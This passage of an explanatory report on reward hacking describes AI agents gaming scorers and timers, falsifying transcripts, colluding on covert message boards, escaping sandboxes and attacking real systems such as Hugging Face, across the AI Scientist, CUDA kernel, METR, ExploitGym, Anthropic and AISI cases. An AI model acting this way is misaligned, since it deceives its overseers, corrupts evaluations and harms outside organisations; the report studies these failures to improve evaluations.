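Partial credit is a poor way to deal with cheating. Giving each of the five cheating runs half a point would produce a score of 45%, the same as for a model that honestly solves 45% of its tasks. Partial credit makes more sense when a task has several goals that an agent can achieve separately, such as solving a passenger's problem and explaining the solution clearly. Anthropic's guide describes scoring such tasks either by requiring the weighted scores to add up to a threshold or by requiring the agent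 to pass every check. An agent that does something it must never do, such as attacking the evaluator's own systems, should fail whatever else it achieves, because under a weighted score a good enough result could make up for the attack.

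## Agents that changed their time limits and timers

A scoring rule is of little use if the agent can alter the measurement it relies on, and measurements of elapsed time are easy to alter. Some agents have tried to extend their time limits, and others have made their programs appear much faster than they were.

### The AI Scientist and its two-hour limit

In August 2024 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced the AI Scientist, a system that runs small machine-learning studies and writes them up as papers for less than $15 each (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *The AI Scientist*). The researchers supplied a short program that trained a small model, and a language model proposed an idea to test. Aider, an existing tool that lets a language model edit code, then changed the program to test the idea, and the system ran it. If a run failed or took too long, the system sent the error back to Aider,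 which could fix the code and try again up to four times.

Lu and colleagues describe several unwelcome results from the AI Scientist. In one run, the system added a line to the experiment file that launched the experiment again. Each new copy launched another, until the researchers had to step in. In another run, it saved a copy of the model after every training update, which took up nearly a terabyte. In some cases where experiments ran over the time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. Dharna and colleagues, who include two of the system's developers, add that one such edit raised the limit from two hours to four.

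### Which file the agent edited

In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed by the case. He interpreted it as an agent acquiring more computing time, storage and copies of itself in order to write a paper, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. He also called the case a "harmless toy example".

A commenter called nostalgebraist, who had read the released code, replied that the agent had not done this. In the released system, the AI Scientist's job is to edit experiment.py, the file that contains the experiment. A separate program runs that file and enforces the time limit, and the agent apparently can't change that program. But Sakana's screenshot shows the agent changing a limit inside experiment.py. On this reading, the agent changed a number in a file it had been told to edit, and the released prompts didn't mention the limit.

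nostalgebraist blamed the relaunching on a confusing prompt. The prompt said that "we will run the command" that starts the experiment after each change, and that the change must "use this command format". The developers meant that the edited file had to work with their command. The model may have thought the file had to contain the command. As for the terabyte of saved copies, nostalgebraist considered it plain waste, since the copies did nothing for the experiment.

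Jimmy Koppel, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, made a similar point about the time limit. Aider shows a language model an error and asks for a fix, so Koppel imagined the model replying, "Certainly, I'll remove the timeout". The 2024 paper supports this, because it lists time-outs among the errors sent back to Aider. So does the model's note in the screenshot, where it responds to run 2 timing out after 7,200 seconds by proposing either to raise the limit or to add a way to handle time-outs.

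The screenshots and the code show which file the agent edited, but little else. nostalgebraist couldn't match the screenshots to any of the released logs, and no released template has a time limit in that place, so the screenshots probably come from an earlier version. nostalgebraist concedes that this version might have included a comment with an instruction to leave the limit alone. It is also unclear whether the edit had any effect, since a bigger number in experiment.py would have changed nothing if a separate program was already enforcing the limit.

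I would not call this cheating on the available evidence, since nobody has produced a rule that the agent broke.

 

Another commenter compared the agent to a junior engineer who raises a time-out to make a failing test pass, and attributed the behavior to misunderstanding more than deception. Changing the limit was still the wrong fix, because a time limit on an experiment has an obvious purpose.

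The agent's freedom to edit also helped the researchers. They had forgotten to create an output folder in one of the templates, and the agent corrected the resulting error in every run that produced a paper. The model received both the missing folder and the time limit as errors to fix, and nothing in the released prompts indicated that only the folder was a mistake.

The published accounts differ in what they claim the agent changed:

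| Account | What the agent edited | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | "the code" | "attempted" |
| Sakana AI's announcement | "its own code" | "tried" |
| Ars Technica, first headline | "its own code" | "modified" |
| Ars Technica, revised headline | "experiment code" | "attempts" |

Edwards (2024) first appeared under the headline *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime*, which Slashdot's post still uses. The article is now titled *Research AI system attempts to modify experiment code to extend runtime*, with a note that the headline was changed for clarity and accuracy. But the exaggeration began with the company, whose announcement described the system as "modifying and launching its own execution script". Dharna and colleagues repeat that phrase two years later. They also call the environment a "controlled sandbox", whereas the 2024 paper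 reports only "minimal direct sandboxing".

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing faster kernels. Kernels are the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU). The system translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing kernels, and then improved the resulting kernels by evolutionary search. According to the announcement, quoted in Import AI (2025), some of them ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's own.

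Other people could run the published kernels, and they discredited the claim within the week. *Sakana walks back claims*, a TechCrunch story, reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found that the code was "wrong in [a] subtle way". In a statement reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited a user called main_horse with discovering that the system had found a way to "cheat". The system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. An update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* records that the company apologized and promised to revise the paper.

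A flaw in a correctness check can produce a spectacular speed because of how the score works:

speed-up = reference time / new kernel's time.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do no work among the common exploits on KernelBench, a benchmark of kernel-writing tasks. The scorer reads a kernel's output from reused memory, which may still contain the correct answer, so an empty kernel can pass. If PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds, an excellent kernel might take 5, for a speed-up of 2, while an empty one might take 0.1, for a speed-up of 100. The timer still measures the empty kernel's running time accurately.

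Sakana's researchers later measured how much difference exploits made. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks with known flaws. Some of the fake kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. In a simple average over 200 tasks, three or four fake hundredfold speed-ups would account for the whole difference.

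Many of the flaws were in the tasks themselves. Some tasks compared the new kernel with a needlessly slow PyTorch version, so even a mediocre kernel looked fast. Others had correct answers so close to zero that rounding errors could be larger than the answers, which made a wrong answer hard to tell from a right one.

### METR's research tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes agents that interfered with the timer directly. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast GPU kernel for running totals, which turn 1, 2, 3 into 1, 3, 6. A processor hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting, so a scorer has to wait for the GPU to finish before it stops the clock. o3's program disabled the function that made the scorer wait. It also searched through the running functions, found the correct answer the scorer had already computed, and returned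 that. The result was correct and seemed to take almost no time.

In another run, o3 returned an object that counted as equal to anything the scorer compared it with. In a third run, which had nothing to do with speed, it replaced a programming contest's scorer with a function that always reported success.

To make its tasks hard to cheat on, METR had tested them on people and AI agents. An early version of o3 still cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of mainly software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or about 30% or more. METR suggests this was because the agent could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder and the surrounding agent software was different.

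o3 hacked one RE-Bench task in every run. The task was to speed up a script that further trains a language model, without noticeably changing the weights it produces (the numbers that training adjusts). *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* points out that an obvious shortcut is to copy the finished weights from the reference version and skip the training.

These rates are probably too low. METR looked for hacking by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model review the runs, with people checking what turned up. On the same runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two methods together found five cases, but only two of those were found by both.

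After o3 made a plan to hack one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its actions were what the user wanted. The ten "no" answers make it hard to argue that o3 couldn't tell that its plan went against the user's intention, whereas the AI Scientist may not have been able to tell. They don't prove that o3 considered the user's intention while making the plan. METR acknowledges that a model might treat these tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are welcome.

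METR tested whether different instructions would stop o3 from hacking the training-script task. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to hack. Asking o3 to use the intended method, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had a nearly negligible effect, and most runs still contained such a plan. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, 14 of 20 runs contained one. Samples of 20 are too small to rule out a modest effect, since 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 88%. But a reduction as large as the one on Cybench, where strict warnings cut cheating attempts by about three quarters, would have been visible.

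METR knew of only one comparable hack by a person on the same tasks, even though it paid people more for better scores. But people had a simpler option because they started their own clocks, and on rare occasions someone started theirs late.

### Moving the clock out of reach

An evaluator can check a proof or a sorted list afterwards on another computer, but has to measure run time while the agent's code is running. The simplest way is for one program to start the clock, call the agent's code and stop the clock. In a language like Python, the agent's code can then replace functions that the rest of the program uses, including the timing functions. It can sometimes access the correct answers too. Google DeepMind's FunSearch evolved programs to solve mathematical problems. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that it once found where the correct answer was stored in memory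 and altered it to make it easier to match.

A time limit is simple to protect. In the released version of the AI Scientist, a separate program stops the experiment, so the run ends on time whatever limit the agent writes in its own file.

Timing a kernel from outside is harder. A separate program could start the agent's code, time it, and compute the correct answer only after the code had finished. This would defeat both o3's search for the answer and the trick with leftover memory. But the measured time would also include starting the agent's program, which can take far longer than the fraction of a millisecond that a small kernel needs. Even in ordinary tests, Lange and colleagues note, work on the main processor can dominate the measured time of small kernels.

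Their own benchmark, robust-kbench, also times kernels but is harder to cheat. It tests each kernel with several kinds of input and starting state and estimates the run time in more than one way. They also had language models screen kernels for errors before running them. The three screening models were right 73% to 82% of the time on sets of 30 kernels, which is accurate enough to save GPU time but not to certify a result.

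Evaluators can also check a measured time without access to the code. A GPU can move only so much data per second, so an operation on a large amount of data can't finish faster than the memory allows. If a kernel has to move 3 gigabytes through memory that carries 3 terabytes per second, it needs at least a millisecond, and a measured time of 0.05 milliseconds must be wrong. The Stanford lab now publishes guidance on checking whether claimed speeds make sense.

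Capping the reward also gives agents less reason to fake extreme speed-ups. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a benchmark on which a change to a program passes if the program still works correctly and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up. A fake hundredfold speed-up scores no higher than an honest pass, but it still passes, so the benchmark's developers also have to look for patches that game the tests.

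When an evaluator finds an exploit, METR recommends repairing the scorer rather than punishing the model in training, because punishment may teach the model to hack in ways that the monitor misses.

Models in 2026 still exploit scorers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested did so, with some of the highest rates in Grok 4. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work through a command line. Frontier models could hack 323 of them, or 16%, when given only the task description. This figure covers every kind of exploit and doesn't separate out those that involved a clock. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies thousands of runs by agents built on three frontier models. Speed tests remain enough of a problem that GPU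 kernels are one of its two settings. The researchers hold back a set of real tasks to check whether a program that scores well during the search is any faster on work the agent hasn't seen.

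## The 2026 security tests whose agents reached real systems

When o3 tampered with a timer, it affected only the test it was taking. In 2026, agents in several security tests broke into the systems of organisations not involved in the tests. In the largest case, OpenAI agents trying to pass a benchmark spent several days attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Two reports describe the attack. One is OpenAI's own technical account. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

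### What OpenAI had assumed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a flag. OpenAI uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so it wanted to see the most its models could do. It switched off the filters that normally block risky cyber activity and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

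The safety of this arrangement depended on isolating the agents. Each agent worked in its own container, and OpenAI assumed that it could reach neither the public internet nor the other agents. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal repository of software packages. The repository's makers had not designed it to hide one user's activity from another, so an agent could see traces of what others were downloading.

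### From a note in May to an intrusion in July

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent that can't open the files it needs tries to reach the internet through the repository. It fails, but leaves a file there. |
| 12 May | Another agent leaves a note in the repository, asking for a missing file. |
| 13 May | Other agents find such notes and start leaving their own. |
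| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the repository. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some of the messages and the forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue. |
| 4–6 July | The repository fails under the load. Staff find that agents have gained administrator access, and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests. |
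| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in it. |

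The first note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agent needed the file for its task and couldn't get it, so the request was reasonable. Anyone who saw only that note would have had little reason to expect an attack on another company two months later.

The June alert is harder to excuse because the staff who responded worked out that agents were using the repository as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the July failure, OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used and erased their messages. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered. The rebuilt repository was still shared, and the main model in the tests had been in training while the earlier board was active. The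 agents had a new board about a day after the tests resumed.

Once inside Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 12 July a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these agents' runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

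OpenAI was slow to suspect that it was responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its data had been affected. Two days later, an alert about strange activity in OpenAI's research systems, which other agents had broken into, led to the investigation that linked OpenAI to the intrusion. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI chose this monitoring after it knew what to look for.

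### The tasks that no model had solved

The agent that started the main message board had spent hours on a task before concluding that the flaw it was supposed to use could not reveal the flag. It then posted the first message, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages.

Many of the others were in the same position. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These are 22% of the benchmark, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

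(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Time probably explains part of this gap. Agents stop working once they solve their task, so those that can't solve it keep exploring and have more chances to find the board. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. That is more than the 198 tasks that no model had solved, some of which may simply be hard. Either the estimate is too high, or models had found correct flags for some of the impossible tasks by other routes.

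### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents didn't need Hugging Face to get their flags, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such check, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. Like many designers, the agents had assumed the environment was stricter than it was, and they spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist.

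Agents put much of their work on the board into making a forbidden solution look like a proper one. Some tried to falsify their own records, and some hoped to tamper with the scoring. For both purposes, they wanted to know how the scorer worked, and they thought they might find out from data stored on Hugging Face from other ExploitGym runs.

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining shared access or credentials. For about 60, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records.

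OpenAI explains the attack more simply, saying the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". It also describes attempts to fool the scorer, but doesn't present them as the reason for the attack. The two accounts overlap, since most agents mentioned both aims and the same file could serve either. I find the independent account more convincing, because an agent that could already calculate its flag had little use for a stolen one. If that account is right, hiding the answers would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking, but telling them truthfully how the scorer worked might have. They would then probably have submitted their calculated flags, which would have invalidated the test but not involved attacking Hugging Face.

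This was cheating in the sense defined earlier, because the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw. Many agents also wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One wrote, "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in.

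A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered the email social engineering. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person or reporting the activity, but found none that did.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. In another, the agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and was rewarded too.

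Both rewards made such actions more likely in later tasks. OpenAI found that cheating and probing off-limits parts of the environment became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply.

This is good evidence that training encouraged the behaviour, because OpenAI could trace individual rewards to individual exploits. It doesn't show how much training contributed to the July attack. To measure that, OpenAI would need to compare the model with one trained the same way but without those rewards.

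OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the test's setup also mattered a great deal. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use, their tendency to break into out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. These results are preliminary, and the test that produced them was built after the attack. But they mean that a model can be far more dangerous in a laboratory's own evaluation than in the product the evaluation is meant to protect.

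OpenAI adds that deciding what to reward can be difficult, because users often want an agent to find a hidden shortcut. Training that penalized every unexpected route would also penalize legitimate ones.

### What six days could establish

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They could read only a tiny part themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the unreleased research model had powered the rest. Wijk and colleagues report that their reading agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

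Some misunderstandings lasted a long time. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages and looked like the name of a project stage. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified entries in about 7% of them. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

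The counts of agents and messages are the most reliable results. To check how complete their transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the main week. The findings about motives are less certain because they rest on classifications that nobody had time to check in detail.

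OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say that the report marks any removal important to their conclusions. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI responded. The evidence about rewards and the missed June warning therefore comes only from OpenAI, though a company would have little reason to invent either admission.

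### Five things an investigator had wrong

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, later listed five things she had been very wrong about before the investigation began:

1. She had assumed that a few agents broke out separately, or that one agent had started several helpers. She had not expected 1,200 separate agents, with 700 of them working together on an attack.
2. She had heard that agents were "leaving notes" for each other, but thought this might be a garbled reference to the summaries that agents write for themselves, or that agents had occasionally come across each other's files. They had in fact built several message boards.
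3. She had thought that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. Most wanted to learn about the scorer.
4. The agents' willingness to help each other surprised her. Some risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something, and agents pressed each other to make such sacrifices.
5. She had not seen agents make sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehaviour before. The team discovered how much effort had gone into falsifying records only on its second-to-last day.

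Lists like this are useful evidence of how well experts can picture what agents will do, but experts rarely publish them. Cotra studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems for a living. Her task was also easier than forecasting, because the attack had already happened and she knew that more than one model had taken part, yet she still imagined something much smaller.

The list would be stronger evidence if she had written down her expectations beforehand. People looking back at a dramatic event may remember what they underestimated better than what they overestimated. OpenAI had also published few details when she formed her first impressions. Her third mistake was easy to make, because OpenAI's own report still gives that explanation.

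### A fictional company with a real address

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three it found, all in tests built by Irregular, an outside security company. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company knew.

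In one test, Irregular invented a target company whose name matched a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and broke into it. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case from its own tests with Irregular, where a model attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. The test setup had two mistakes, the internet connection and the shared name. Without the connection, the model could not have reached the site, and with a different name, it would have had no obvious real company to attack.

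An open connection could cause trouble even without such a coincidence. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. In the third, an unreleased model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had said it believed it was in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic writes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did until the evidence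 was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

In these experiments Opus 4.7, by contrast, already accepted that its target was real, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of the permitted targets might therefore have prevented the name mix-up, but it's less certain that better information would have stopped Mythos 5.

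The later assessment also reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic's first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It admits that it had not anticipated any of this in its tests before release. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area.

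### When the evaluator had opened the door

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI ran a simulated network exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so they are not independent evidence of how often agents take such actions.

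In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

The agents also helped each other, although AISI was testing them separately. One offered to collaborate in messages on a public website, and left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents had communicated through a shared repository.

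AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, which led agents to conclude that they could not succeed without leaving the permitted area. But in other runs, agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had everything they needed. The instructions listed the networks agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not specify how agents could use the internet.

AISI knew that its agents had internet access. It had weighed the risk and judged it acceptable for earlier models, but did not revisit that judgment soon enough as models improved. Although it also knew that models cheat in capture-the-flag tests, it had not expected them to use that access against real people.

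In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." That fits the first stages of the Irregular cases well, because the agents were looking for a target and had been told that everything was simulated. It fits the AISI case less well, because AISI had asked for an attack on a simulated network, which did not include deceiving a volunteer programmer.

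### Lawsuits and investigations

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general says OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state wants a court to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

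The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If so, the public cases are a small part of the total, but OpenAI has not published a list showing how serious the others were.

OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", though it concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. By the end of June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicate through the repository and use it to reach other systems, so they had good reason to expect more of this behavior as the test continued. Calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" still goes too far if that includes the choice of Hugging Face or the number of agents involved.

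It is unclear whether European law covers such tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act reaches. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were still assessing the companies' answers. Formal investigations could open before the end of the month, and the companies could be fined up to 3% of their yearly sales.

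## Creativity of the optimizer or error of the designer

California calls the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, and OpenAI calls it a rare coincidence. Many earlier cases led to a similar argument over whether the optimizer had invented something or the test was so badly built that any search would have found a way around it.

### The case for invention

Lehman and colleagues adopt the "standard definition" of creativity, under which a result is creative if it is both original and effective. The definition doesn't require foresight or intention, which they agree evolution lacks. They consider it parochial to deny that evolution is creative when a human who invented the same things would get the credit.

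The best evidence for crediting the optimizer with creativity comes from cases with no flaw to exploit. Claude Fable 5 produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and AlphaGo played move 37, though nobody had made a mistake in stating the conjecture or the rules of Go. The same kinds of search also find loopholes, so anyone who credits a search for surprising results they welcome needs a reason not to credit it for loopholes.

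A surprising outcome doesn't prove that the designer was careless. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result in computer science that, for many programs, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them. A designer can understand every line of an evolutionary algorithm and still not know what it will produce.

Both conditions in the definition, originality and effectiveness, depend on a point of view. GenProg's sorting program, which always returned an empty list, was effective at passing tests but not at sorting. It was original only in that its designers hadn't thought of it. If surprising the designer is enough for originality, a designer's carelessness would make the same program more creative.

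### The case for broken tests

The opposing argument is that some of these loopholes were too easy to find to be evidence of inventiveness. A tall body falls over without any help from evolution, and a boat that steers at random will eventually hit a target beside the course.

The fixes also suggest that the fault lay in the test. When Sims changed the test's timing, his creatures could no longer score by toppling, even though the evolutionary search was as inventive as before.

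People can also forget how much of an agent's route humans supplied. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses a famous story in which GPT-4 reportedly posed as a blind person to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

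This position's claim that any search would have found the loophole is too strong. Players took more than 20 years to find a way to jump straight to the credits of Super Mario World, and a search that only follows the score would fail to find most routes of that kind.

### What the ape-language research got wrong

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI make a broader criticism of the evidence in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and admirers took this as a newly invented phrase. Herbert Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's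 famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in some AI studies. In later results from Palisade's chess experiment, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and they accept that this justifies saying it often hacked the game. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as hacks because the model might have been trying to confuse the chess engine, though such moves may simply be bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs, compare it with a control condition, and say what a more boring explanation would predict.

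Defenders of the criticised research reply that a single example is enough for some purposes. If an evaluator believes that a flag proves a model exploited the intended flaw, one flag obtained another way refutes that belief. One example can also be good evidence of ability when the behaviour is too elaborate to be an accident, as when o1-preview relaunched a broken challenge with a new start-up instruction.

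Neither reply helps establish how often the behavior occurs. Summerfield and colleagues compare the problem to judging a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and the way to tell is to see whether it keeps happening. They concede that their comparison with ape research does not hold in one respect, because AI models improve quickly and a study that waits for every possible control may come out too late to matter.

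Their criticism has been somewhat weaker since 2025, because systematic counts such as AISI's now exist. It still applies to the older anecdotes and to one-off events like the Hugging Face attack, which had no control group.

### How to tell an open door from a hard route

Three questions help to separate a gaping hole from a real discovery.

One way to distinguish an optimizer's creativity from a designer's error is to ask whether many unrelated systems find the same hole. On CVE-Bench they did, which suggests the designer made an error. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI checked five models on 498 tasks, and only o4-mini passed any by fitting its code to the tests or removing checks, which it did in five tasks. All five models faced the same weak tests, so the weakness alone can't explain what o4-mini did. This method is limited because language models learn from much of the same text, so they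 are never entirely unrelated, and because independent searches can also converge on a good idea.

The number of steps that earn nothing until the last one works also matters. Suppose a blind search has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. A one-step route then takes about ten tries, a three-step route about 1,000 and a six-step route about a million. Steps that raise the score immediately don't count, because the search can build on each of them. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) reports that exploits now involve more steps, and more complex ones. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers. This exploit was not easy, since it succeeded twice and failed 16 times.

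The last question is whether a competent reviewer would have found the problem in an hour. The table below gives rough answers for six cases. Its step counts and last column are judgments rather than measurements.

| Case | Did unrelated systems find it? | Steps with no reward of their own | Could a reviewer find it in an hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting program that returns an empty list | unknown | none | yes |
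| Server flooded with random data | yes | none | probably |
| Seekers riding on boxes | unknown | about 3 | unlikely |
| o1-preview's relaunched challenge | unknown | about 4 | the open service, yes; the whole route, unlikely |
| Button presses that start Super Mario World's credits | no, players shared their methods | dozens | no |
| Jacobian counterexample | no | unknown | there was no flaw to find |

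The first two cases look like designer error and the last like discovery. In the o1-preview case, a reviewer who scanned the network would probably have noticed the open management service, just as the model did. Predicting that a model would use it to restart a broken challenge and print the flag is much harder, but the reviewer wouldn't have needed to, because closing the service would have blocked the route.

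A fair version of the one-hour test needs reviewers who don't know what the optimizer did. Before releasing a task, an evaluator could ask them to list its loopholes, then compare the list with what agents later find. The published accounts of these six cases don't report such a trial.

### Twenty-five scenarios, twenty models

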